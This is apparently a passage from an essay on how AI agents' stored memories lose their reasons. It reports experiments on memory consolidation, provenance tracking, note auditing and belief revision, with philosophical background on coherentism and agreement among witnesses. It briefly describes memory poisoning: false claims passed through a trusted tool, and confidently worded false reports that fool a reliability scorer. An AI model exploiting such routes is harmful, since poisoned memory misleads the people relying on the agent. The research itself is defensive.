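Frise has an objection to preservation that applies to the case of Fred. Suppose the person got the name from a friend, has forgotten that the friend was the source, and now learns that this friend is very bad with names. If the belief is still justified, its justification comes from evidence that the person now has reason to reject. If it is no longer justified, the person has lost their justification by learning something that seems to them unrelated to Fred.

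The argument over guesses mixes the question of what a person should believe, given what they have left, with the question of how well founded the belief is. Feldman and McGrath have a good answer to the first, while reliabilists and preservationists care about the second. An overseer wants to know how well founded a note is, but someone who has only the note can answer only the first question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a view on which remembering is like reading one's own diary. Barnett objects that if someone has forgotten the reasons for two beliefs, and one began with much better reasons than the other, the diary view wrongly treats them as equally justified. Whatever the truth about people, an agent with a memory file really is reading a diary, and it really does have to treat such notes alike. Suppose 80 of its 100 notes came from documents and are right 95%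 of the time, while the other 20 were guesses and are right 40% of the time. If the notes all look the same, the agent should give each one the average:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

That is eleven points too low if the note came from a document and more than twice as high as it should be if the note was a guess. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the error that comes from losing the reasons for a belief.

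### How often memory systems store the wrong thing

Some notes are wrong from the moment the software writes them. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this for several products that extract facts from conversations and store them. Earlier tests mostly asked questions at the end, so a wrong answer could have come from storing a fact badly, failing to update it, or misusing it. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues invented 20 users, each with a life story that changes over the years, and generated about 30,000 rounds of conversation between them and an assistant. They also listed nearly 15,000 facts that a good system should store. Human annotators examined over half of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct. The researchers had the model GPT-4o compare the systems' notes with the list.

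| System | Listed facts found | Accuracy of stored notes | Updates made correctly | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% |
| Mem0 with graph storage | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | 47.3% | 52.3% |

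Much of the error in the accuracy scores lay in extra notes that nobody needed, since notes that matched an important fact on the list scored between 86% and 92%. The update scores are more worrying. Systems rarely changed a fact to something wrong (about 1% of cases at most), but they often failed to record a change at all. A user might report that their health had become poor while the memory still listed it as good. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the missed updates to systems never having stored the original fact, in which case no outdated note was left behind. In a longer version of the test, with irrelevant conversation added until each user had a million tokens, Mem0 made only 1.5% of updates correctly, while MemOS made 65.3%.

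The test also included conversations in which the assistant said something false about the user, and the user neither confirmed nor corrected it. The systems stored between 19% and 55% of these false statements. Someone reading the memory later could easily mistake one for something the user had said.

Some newer systems do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports 94.6% of updates correct and 5.1% missed on the shorter test. But *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which has a separate component for checking each change, still missed 48.6% of updates, and the system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) missed 41.4%. Checking notes before storing them is also hard for a language model. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined 391 notes, 78 of which had no support in the conversation history or contradicted it. A Qwen model that vetted the notes with access to the wider history approved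 81% of those 78.

### From hearsay to flat statements

*HaluMem* scores whether a note has the right content, so a system could score perfectly while discarding every sign of how that content was known. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens when an agent acts on notes that have lost those signs. The agent in the main experiments controls access to a company's resources. Each user has one of four clearance levels (viewer, editor, admin or owner), and the agent can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine the user's clearance. A user called Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory describes her as an admin, and the agent usually has nothing else to consult.

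Kwon tested five models in this role: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The memories came from two products, mem0 and LangMem. Both use a language model to rewrite conversations as short standalone facts, a step called consolidation. A control system stored each remark word for word.

Both products turned all five casual remarks about Alice's promotion into flat statements that she was an admin, whereas the control kept the original wording. The result hardly changed when Kwon tried four different models as mem0's writer. Kwon says the products turned hedged remarks into confident facts, but none of the five remarks contained a word like "probably". The test mainly shows that consolidation drops the speaker and the casual setting.

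There is better evidence that consolidation removes expressed doubt. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave mem0 the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", and mem0 stored as fact that she had been promoted "around late July or early August 2026", a date nobody had mentioned. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon also tested Zep, which is designed to reconcile new information with old, on claims about twelve people. Zep turned rumours into facts for eleven of the twelve but never did this to a claim containing "probably".

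Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found a similar loss in a larger test. They combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models and tested each combination on 350 conversations in which a claim came from somewhere other than the user, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of these claims were stored with more authority than their source justified, for example as a decision the user had made. This happened to 17.8% of all claims on average. The systems stored only 26.0% of the claims, so about two-thirds of the stored claims had gained undue authority.

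These tests used conversations built to contain doubtful claims, and ordinary records may contain far fewer. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon also had a model write notes from real business emails and labelled a sample by hand. Of 29 bad notes, only 2 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification, while the other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. In one, the model wrote that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, because an email had asked them both whether logistics could build a report. By comparison, 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations full of hearsay had lost a qualification. Kwon was the only labeller, and a second pass over 40 notes matched the first on only 70%, so the exact shares are uncertain. The contract date is more like the business emails, so an overseer should probably worry more about a misreading than about a lost qualification.

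### Confident wording counts for more than the source

To find out what the agents were responding to, Kwon put differently worded versions of the same false claim about Alice into their memory. The table gives the share of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
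| Flat, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure repeats because of the mix of requests. It is the rate that results from granting everything a real admin would be allowed. Naming a source made almost no difference, except that Haiku was more careful with a claim credited to a user. Wording that expressed doubt made a large difference. When Alice was an admin but the memory flatly described her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied every legitimate request, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the results.

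Some hedges had little effect. With "Alice is reportedly an admin", four of the five models wrongly granted 81% of requests, the same as for a flat statement, and Llama granted 68%. The models' written reasoning suggests different causes, though it isn't a sure guide to how they reached their decisions. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt in the 19 grants examined for each. Sonnet did so in 18 of 19 but granted access anyway, so it may have required too little evidence before acting.

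Most of these models were small or dated by late 2026, and stronger ones may read hedges better. GPT-5.4, the strongest that Kwon tried, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the memory contained hearsay. But even a strong model can't respond to a hedge that consolidation has already removed.

### When the world changes and the note does not

A note can also mislead when it was true at first and nobody did anything wrong. Kwon built conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin and the talk then moves to other things. In one version, someone later says in the same conversation that she has lost the role. Both mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. In the other version, Alice loses the role but nobody mentions it in that conversation. Both products kept the flat statement that she had been promoted, and the agent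 wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

The agent never had a reason for doubt here, so it had not forgotten one. The belief was justified at first, so preserving its original justification would not have helped. Michael Huemer has argued that a remembered belief should become less justified as time passes, because memory may fail. Facts about jobs and contracts also change. An agent could follow his advice only if its notes included their age and the kind of fact they recorded.

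A correction may fail to help even when it arrives. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), an agent's memory held both a fact and a conclusion drawn from it. The agent answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when the experimenters corrected only the fact, and 99.6% when they also removed the old conclusion. This resembles Frise's puzzle about Fred, since the belief survives after the evidence for it has failed. Kwon's earlier *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that when a memory keeps a wrong conclusion without the work behind it, a model tends to repeat the wrong answer even after being told of the error, whereas with an empty memory the model declined to answer.

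### Tags, distrust and a second source

Attaching a warning to the memory helps some models but not others. Kwon added a label noting that the clearance was recorded earlier and never verified. In one set of tests, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests without the label. With it, the rate fell to 18% for Sonnet, 33% for Haiku and 71% for Llama, but didn't change for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Kwon's explanation is that a label leaves the sentence beside it as confident as before, whereas "Alice is probably an admin" makes the claim itself tentative.

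The label also did harm when the memory was right. Haiku escalated 74% of the requests it should have decided, and Sonnet escalated 42%. More fundamentally, true and false memories carry the same label, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and even an agent that paid full attention to it would learn nothing about which memories to believe.

Kwon then told the agent directly that the memory was unreliable and that the agent must escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero for all five models. But when the memory was correct, all five escalated every request instead of deciding any themselves, because the memory was their only evidence of Alice's clearance.

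Writing better notes helps more than labelling them. When Kwon told the model that writes the notes to keep any doubt the speaker had expressed, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on facts that someone had stated confidently. Kwon (2026) also found, in *Explicit, Not Longer*, that doubt written in a labelled field survived later compression about 15 percentage points more often than doubt written in brackets. Preserving doubt can't help with Alice's lost role, however, because the original statement was true and nobody doubted it.

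The agents decided correctly again once they could compare the memory with another source. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, while the memory described her as an admin. All three decided all 30 requests correctly, without escalating any. When the directory and the memory agreed, the models granted the legitimate requests. They also followed the directory when the memory contained a flat statement with no warning, so the improvement came from the second source rather than the instruction to be suspicious.

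Kwon designed the directory to always be right, and the agent's instructions described it as authoritative. An agent that ignored its memory and read only the directory would have scored just as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents can weigh two fallible sources against each other, such as a memory and a directory that nobody has updated since Alice changed jobs. The scenarios were also artificial and few. The tests of labels and instructions used 15 scenarios in which the memory was wrong and 12 in which it was right, and each version of the outdated promotion had only four conversations. The results show how a lost reason can lead to a wrong decision, but not how often this happens in companies that use such agents.

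## Keeping the reasons with the record

The agents in Kwon's tests had to trust or distrust a bare sentence about Alice's clearance. If the memory had also recorded the claim's provenance, such as who mentioned her promotion and when, an overseer could have investigated it even without a staff directory. When a checker can't find out whether a belief is true, provenance lets them ask the easier questions of whether the agent had good grounds for the belief when it wrote it down and whether those grounds still hold. For the contract, the checker would ask whether the agent read "30 June" in the signed document and whether anything has replaced that document since.

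### What provenance can settle

Provenance is only evidence about whether a belief is true, and its strength depends on how often well-founded beliefs turn out to be right. A well-founded belief about the contract's date could be false because the person who typed the contract wrote June instead of July, or because the two companies agreed an extension by phone and nobody wrote it down. An agent with no grounds for its belief may also have guessed the date correctly.

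The agent with 80 notes from documents and 20 guesses could not tell them apart, so it had to give every note a probability of 84%. If each note records its source, the agent can give the notes from documents 95% and the guesses 40%. About 90% of its true notes came from documents, compared with 25% of its false ones, so a document source has a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 in favor of a note being true. Recording sources doesn't reduce the number of false notes, but it shows the agent that most of them are among the guesses. Someone still has to measure the 95% and the 40% by comparing a sample of notes with surviving sources.

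### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Computer scientists were storing reasons alongside beliefs in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) outlined a system that attaches justifications to a program's beliefs and updates the beliefs when the justifications change. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. A justification usually lists other beliefs that together support the new one. It can also require the program not to hold a certain belief, which lets the program make assumptions and drop them later.

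An agent using such a system might store three beliefs about the supplier:

| Belief | Recorded justification |
|---|---|
| The contract ends on 30 June | The signed contract gives that date, and the agent has no belief that an amendment changed it |
| A new supplier must be ready by 1 July | The contract ends on 30 June |
| Payments to this supplier stop after June | Either the contract ends on 30 June, or the finance director has cancelled the July budget |

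Now a signed amendment arrives that moves the end date to 30 September. The update runs as follows:

1. The agent adds the belief that an amendment changed the date.
2. The justification for "30 June" required the absence of that belief, so it fails. The date has no other justification, and the system marks it as no longer believed.
3. The system follows its recorded links to the beliefs that used the date. The need for a new supplier by 1 July rested on the date alone, so the system withdraws that too.
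4. The belief that payments stop after June stays, because the finance director's decision supports it separately.

The system keeps the withdrawn beliefs and their justifications on file. If the amendment turns out to be an unsigned draft, the agent gives up its belief in the amendment, and the system restores the other two beliefs without working them out again.

Each chain of support must also end in something other than the belief itself. Suppose the agent derived a calendar reminder from the contract date, and someone later listed the reminder as a reason for the date. If the agent then stopped trusting the contract, the reminder and the date could not justify each other. This requirement rules out one form of the circular reasoning in Roxanne's notebook, provided the links are recorded.

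The recorded links also help when beliefs conflict. If the supplier sends an invoice for services in August, the system can trace the conflict to the assumption that there was no amendment, instead of searching through everything the agent believes. It identifies the assumptions that could be wrong, but the agent needs other evidence to choose among them. Doyle later used the term "reason maintenance", which is more accurate than "truth maintenance" because the system never compares a belief with the world.

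*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) links this design to the foundations approach, in which an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory justification. The rival coherence approach ignores where beliefs came from. An agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with the others, and gives up as few as possible when something changes. Under that approach, the agent might still believe that it needs a new supplier by 1 July, because a contract ending in September doesn't contradict this. But a strict foundations approach is awkward for people, because they would have to give up their belief about Fred's name as soon as they forgot how they learned it.

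Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that an account of belief change must include the arguments behind the beliefs, not only the beliefs and their logical relations. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, however, proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In practice, the agent still needs stored information to determine that it should drop the July deadline and keep the budget decision, and a plain list of beliefs does not contain that information.

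### Recording what a verdict rests on

Doyle's system received its justifications from the program that drew the conclusions. A language-model agent's reasons are scattered through its conversations, so something has to extract them. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tether, a memory that extracts the reasons for one kind of belief, the result of an earlier check.

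Their agent publishes software libraries and other items, and it must not publish anything that fails verification. An item passes only if it is sound itself and everything it depends on passes. Suppose a library passed because the AI model it uses passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Weeks later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The agent's note that the library passed was accurate when written but is now out of date. The user mentioned only the key, so nothing in the message shows that the library is affected.

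Tether handles this in three steps:

1. When the agent stores a verdict, a language model also lists the exact versions of the items that the verdict rests on.
2. Whenever the agent consults its memory, ordinary software follows these links through the whole store, including notes that the agent will not see.
3. If anything behind a passing verdict has failed, or the memory mentions a newer version of it, the software shows the verdict as "not established". The agent can then run the check again.

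Wang and colleagues tested this on 720 simulated requests to publish 2,903 items, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. They compared Tether with the same memory without links, with three existing products, and with an agent that checked everything. Graphiti is the engine behind Zep, and A-Mem stores messages as linked notes.

| Memory | Share of items with a failed dependency that the agent published | Checks per request |
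|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
| Facts without links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

With Tether, the agent was almost as safe as when it checked everything, and it made 37% fewer checks. With A-Mem and Graphiti, it was fairly safe, mainly because it rechecked most items anyway. A cruder method, which discards every earlier passing verdict whenever anything fails, was as safe as Tether for these items but needed 32% more checks.

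Having the agent read more notes did not work as well as linking them. With the unlinked memory, the agent decided 657 items from an out-of-date pass when it could not see a note about the failure, and it published 645 of them. When it could see such a note, it still published 199 of 318. Even when the researchers showed the whole store to both the model writing the notes and the agent reading them, the agent published 25% of the items with a failed dependency. Tether's rate also rose from 0.3% to 2.6% when the agent reasoned about the linked notes itself instead of having software withdraw the verdicts.

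This approach depends on recording the dependencies. In the main tests, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check, and the model recorded 99.8% of them. When users stated dependencies in a separate session before the check, the model recorded 84%, and the agent published 9.4% of the items with a failed dependency. When users stated them two sessions after the check, the model recorded 66%, and the agent published 22.1% of those items. In the tests with separate sessions, the agent published 1 of the 370 items with a failed dependency whose recorded chain was complete, and 40 of the 81 whose chain had a gap.

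Long chains are especially fragile. If each link has an independent probability p of being missing, the probability that a chain of d links has a gap is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

If 5% of links are missing, about 14% of three-link chains have a gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that when links are incomplete, an agent that must avoid even one bad publication should still check everything.

The record must also include the failure. In a replay of 24 real security advisories for software written in Go, users sometimes mentioned an advisory only in passing, as a range of affected versions. In those cases, the agent published two-thirds of the directly affected versions, with or without Tether. Likewise, Tether could not have corrected the memory of Alice's old role if nobody had told the agent that she had lost it.

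These experiments also gave the agent a verification tool that was always right, and no such tool exists for the contract. If someone discovered an amendment but its text was missing, a memory like Tether could withdraw "30 June" and leave the agent with no end date. The agent would then at least not let the contract lapse because of an outdated note.

### Checking a note while its source is present

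Links can't correct a note that was wrong from the start. If the agent misread the contract, its note and everything linked to it will stay in place until someone finds the mistake. The best time to find it is when the agent writes the note, because a checker can still compare the note with the contract. Once the contract is gone, no one can tell from the note's wording whether the agent read the date or guessed it.

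Early checks also stop a mistake from spreading. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors persist and accumulate in a memory that rewrites itself, whereas a lookup error affects only that lookup. The paper proposes checking each change for consistency before the agent consolidates it.

A checker still has to decide how much of the source to read. *Memory Is a Derivation* introduced an auditing method, DerivAudit, to study this. The researchers took 400 notes that language models had written about long conversations, each with citations to supporting passages. They judged each note first on its cited passages alone, then with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the history. They excluded later conversations and did not count the agent's earlier notes as independent evidence.

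The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes from one set of conversations and 51.0% from the other. The wider history supplied the missing support for about 60% of these notes in each set, so an overseer who read only the citations would have wrongly faulted those notes. But between 17% and 21% of all notes remained unsupported. The labels came from two model assessments, with a further blinded judgment where the two disagreed. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of the labels.

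Some unsupported notes combined true statements into a false one. In one conversation, the user, Sharon Brown, hoped to set up a sports academy and had a supportive circle of friends. The note described her as actively building the academy with their support. To catch such cases, DerivAudit splits a note into the claims that must all hold for it to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" is true only if the user moved to Boston, there was a new job, and the job was the reason for the move.

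Finding the right passages did not make language models good at rejecting bad notes. The researchers asked three models to accept or reject the 391 notes with settled labels, and the table gives some of the results. It also includes ConsistencyGate, a separate method whose results are not directly comparable because it was tested on different notes. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published rates.

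| Check | Model | Good notes accepted | Bad notes accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DerivAudit, citations only | Qwen | 90.4% | 84.6% | 1.07 |
| DerivAudit, wider history and each part of the note | Qwen | 90.7% | 76.9% | 1.18 |
| DerivAudit, wider history and each part of the note | Gemma | 93.9% | 59.0% | 1.59 |
| DerivAudit, wider history and each part of the note | Llama | 97.4% | 88.5% | 1.10 |
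| ConsistencyGate, short invented texts | Qwen | 100% | 1.2% | about 80 |
| ConsistencyGate, long real conversations | Qwen | 58% | 30% | 1.9 |
| ConsistencyGate, conversations about personal facts | Qwen | 93% | 54% | 1.7 |

About 80% of the DerivAudit notes were good before any check. Of the notes Qwen accepted after its most thorough check, about 83% were good. A check made when a note is written has better evidence available than a later one, but a model can still use that evidence poorly.

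Before storing a fact, *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) asks a model five times to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports it. It stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li tested this on equal numbers of correct facts and facts with planted errors. The share of wrong facts in memory fell from 50% to 1.2% for short invented texts, and to 34.1% and 36.7% for two sets of real conversations. Some other models did better. For example, Gemma reduced the 34.1% figure to 18.9%.

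The excellent result comes from an easy test built on only five texts, all short and unambiguous, and some of the planted errors plainly contradicted them. In the tests on real conversations, the gate checked each new fact against existing memory, where the researchers had already put the correct facts. Those tests therefore measured whether new facts were coherent with existing memory.

The repetition itself added little. On the invented texts, with a more lenient threshold, asking Qwen ten times instead of once reduced the share of wrong facts only from 6.9% to 5.6%. The answers came from the same model reading the same text, so they probably shared most of their mistakes. Asking a model repeatedly without giving it a source is a different test, and a weaker one for this purpose.

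### The cost of turning notes away

Stricter checks also reject good notes. ConsistencyGate rejected 42% of the correct facts in the long conversations, where people had often implied a fact or spread it over many turns. DerivAudit found that a model can reject a good note because it has more to check. When models were asked to confirm four additional true details, with the note and the evidence unchanged, acceptance of good notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, though it barely changed with Qwen.

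A missing note can do as much damage as a wrong one. When the researchers replaced a correct note with a distorted one, failures on later questions rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the note raised them by 93 to 99 points. The researchers chose questions that needed the missing information, so these figures don't measure how often a typical agent would fail this way. But they do show why rejecting notes when in doubt is not a safe default, particularly when the source is about to disappear and the agent can't write the note again.

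An agent can keep a doubtful claim without storing it as fact. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* describes a system that checks information before storing it and has a separate "flagged bin" for contested content, alongside its working, summarised and archival memory. The paper reports fewer false memories and better answers on existing tests. For the contract, an agent could keep "30 June, from a blurred scan" in such a bin until it found a second source. It would have to keep the words "from a blurred scan" too, although consolidation tends to remove such details.

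### Limiting a belief by where it came from

Provenance can also determine how far new evidence moves a belief. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory called Nous that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as each possible end date. Every incoming report has a reliability r between 0 and 1, which is the lower of two scores:

r = min(score for its origin, score for its wording)

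Hedged wording can lower a report's reliability, but confident wording can never raise it above the limit for the report's origin. The limit matters because anyone can write confidently. When Singh phrased false reports in an authoritative style, the part of the system that scores wording gave them an average of 0.96.

If a fact has only two possible values, a report multiplies the odds of the value it names by r / (1 − r). A report with r = 0.9 multiplies them by 9, and one with r = 0.5 leaves them unchanged. Singh set four trusted reports against up to 50 false ones from a source with a limit of 0.2. Under this rule, the false reports never changed the belief. They changed it every time in a memory that kept the latest value, and also in one that followed the majority once there were ten false reports.

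The protection fails when the limit is a little above 0.5. At r = 0.55, each false report multiplies the odds by only 1.22, but 50 of them multiply the odds by about 22,800. Four trusted reports at 0.9 multiply the odds by only 6,561 in the other direction, so the false value comes out as more likely. The formula treats the 50 reports as conditionally independent, even though they may all be copies of one claim. Values of r below 0.5 cause a different problem, because a report then counts against the value it names. An untrusted web page with r = 0.2 that gives 30 September would make the agent more confident of 30 June.

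A low limit also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If the supplier's new end date first appeared in a forwarded email from an unknown address, Nous might ignore it for the same reason it ignores large numbers of false reports. On ordinary conversations, where few reports conflict, the whole method did about as well as keeping the latest value.

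Singh assigned the trust levels by hand in these simulations, so the results don't show that a system could work them out itself. When an attacker passed a false claim through a trusted tool and the claim took on the tool's trust level, the attack succeeded every time. To prevent this, the memory system has to trace each claim back to its original source, which Singh describes as the hard part of the problem.

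### When the provenance is only another claim

A note that reads "30 June, source: contract.pdf" contains two stored beliefs, and the source can be wrong as easily as the date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies provenance by how it was produced. The software running an agent can log that the agent opened contract.pdf at 10:02. A person or model can judge afterwards that the file supports the date. The agent can also name the file as its source, which is the weakest kind of provenance because the agent may cite something it never used.

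Even a perfect log shows only that an agent used a source, not whether the source supports what the agent wrote. If the agent opened a contract and then wrote "30 June", the log would be the same whether the date in the contract was 30 June or 30 July. A checker needs the text itself to tell the difference. A copy of the relevant sentence, saved by the software when the agent reads it, is much more useful than a file name because the checker can still read it if the file is deleted.

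Someone could also alter the log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few reports of protection against this in the systems they surveyed, so a reader mostly has to trust whoever holds the record. If every log needed another log to verify it, the problem of the criterion would return. In practice, an overseer can stop at a log that the agent cannot edit, as with the accuracy score stored out of the agent's reach.

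Often nobody recorded the reasons. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a particular run. With only the code, a reader can run such a system again, but may get a different result and learn little about how it reached the published one.

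A company that starts keeping provenance today will still lack it for its older notes. If it still has the conversations behind them, it can search those for support, as DerivAudit does, and may find it for many notes with poor citations. If it has deleted the conversations, it can't reconstruct the reasons from the notes and can only compare each note with the agent's other beliefs.

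## When agreement among beliefs is evidence of truth

A company that has deleted a contract and the conversations about it can still check whether its agent's notes agree with each other. In the example, the calendar reminder and the budget notes are both consistent with an end date of 30 June. People tend to find such agreement convincing, and philosophers have worked out fairly precisely when it should convince them.

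### Coherentism and two objections to it

Coherentism is the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together. It responds to a regress of reasons. Suppose Lucy expects to pass tomorrow's exam because she did well in earlier ones. She needs a reason to believe that she did well, then a reason to believe that reason, and so on. Foundationalists think the regress ends with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that it never starts, because justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by being part of a coherent system. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) quotes the philosopher Alexius Meinong's comparison to playing cards, which can't stand up alone but can hold each other up.

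According to the isolation objection, a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent, as a good novel is, and have nothing to do with the world. The alternative-systems objection is that every coherent system is contradicted by others that are just as coherent. If someone changed every June in the agent's notes to September, and moved the reminder from 31 May to 31 August, the notes would fit together as well as before, so their coherence is no reason to prefer one version to the other.

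Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. For BonJour, these are beliefs that occur to a person without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. A coherent system full of such beliefs has an advantage over a coherent novel, because the beliefs arose separately and could have conflicted. BonJour thought their agreement could count as evidence even if none of them had any credibility of its own, though the philosopher from whom he took his main example disagreed.

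### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the example of several rather unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. Any one of them would be weak evidence, and the story may be unlikely to begin with. But false witnesses have a huge number of stories to choose from, so several of them would be very unlikely to choose the same one, whereas witnesses telling the truth would agree. Lewis compared agreement among false witnesses to repeatedly drawing a marble from a very large collection and getting the only white one each time.

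Lewis held that agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth only if they report independently and each has at least slight credibility. If independence were not required, he argues in a passage quoted in Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002), unreliable witnesses could serve the truth by meeting to agree on a story.

Lewis thought that apparent memories could support each other in the same way. If someone seems to remember locking a door, that alone makes it somewhat more probable that they did. Nobody can say by how much, but he thought this hardly mattered. If memories start with less credibility, they have to fit together more closely before a person can rely on them. If they started with none, no amount of agreement would make them credible.

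Memories rarely match word for word the way witnesses' stories can. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, quotes a more realistic example from James Van Cleve. Someone seems to remember a commotion in the night, a smell of skunk, and reports of a skunk in the neighbourhood. In the morning they find the dustbin knocked over. Each of these makes the others more likely, although no two have the same content.

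BonJour accepted that the witnesses must be independent, but thought Lewis had failed to see that his own example shows "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that with enough agreement, the only available explanation would be that the witnesses were telling the truth, even if everyone knew they were habitual liars.

### Why worthless reports stay worthless

On the usual way of putting BonJour's claim into probabilities, it is false. Suppose two witnesses each report that A is true, and call their reports E₁ and E₂. Assume that A is neither certain nor impossible at the start, that each report has some chance of occurring, and that two conditions hold:

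- The reports are conditionally independent, whether A is true or false: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).
- Each report is worthless by itself: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A).

The proof has four steps:

1. Bayes' theorem gives P(A | E₁) = P(A) × P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁). The first report is worthless, so the left side equals P(A), and therefore P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁).
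2. P(E₁) is a weighted average of P(E₁ | A) and P(E₁ | not-A). Since it equals one of them, it equals the other too. The first witness is therefore exactly as likely to report A when it is false as when it is true. Call this probability a, and call the second witness's equivalent b.
3. By conditional independence, the probability of getting both reports is a × b if A is true and a × b if A is false. It is therefore a × b overall.
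4. Bayes' theorem now gives P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A) × ab / ab = P(A).

A report with no credibility of its own has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of these ratios still gives 1. If each ratio is even slightly above 1, the product is larger than any single ratio, so slightly credible reports together give stronger evidence than one alone. Michael Huemer published the result for matching reports in 1997. Olsson extended it to reports of different but related claims, such as smelling a skunk and being told that one is nearby.

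The result depends on independence as well as on credibility. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and A is the claim that they match. Learning only that the first coin landed heads leaves the probability of A at ½, and so does learning only that the second landed heads. Learning both makes A certain. The proof of the result doesn't apply here because the two outcomes aren't independent given A, since the first coin's outcome determines the second's if the coins match.

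But two tails would also prove that the coins match. As Poston explains, Huemer later showed that whenever two reports are worthless separately but together raise the probability of a claim, the absence of both reports must raise it too. The coins are therefore a poor model for witnesses, since nobody becomes more confident that a suspect is guilty because two witnesses failed to name him.

### A hundred suspects

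Suppose a crime has 100 equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 suspects at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 0.10. If he is innocent, the probability is 0.90 / 99, or about 0.0091, so the likelihood ratio is 11.

The odds that Smith is guilty start at 1 to 99. One report against him raises them to 11 to 99, a probability of 0.10. A second, independent report raises them to 121 to 99, a probability of 0.55. So two witnesses who are each wrong nine times out of ten are more likely to be right than wrong when they agree. The table repeats the calculation for more and less accurate witnesses.

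| How often each witness is right | After one report | After two that agree | After three that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10%, but the others copy the first | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Agreement between two witnesses is not evidence that they are right if each does no better than picking a name at random. Suppose each is right 1% of the time. They are then as unlikely to agree on a particular wrong name as on the right one. The probability that both name Smith is 0.01 × 0.01 whether he is guilty or innocent.

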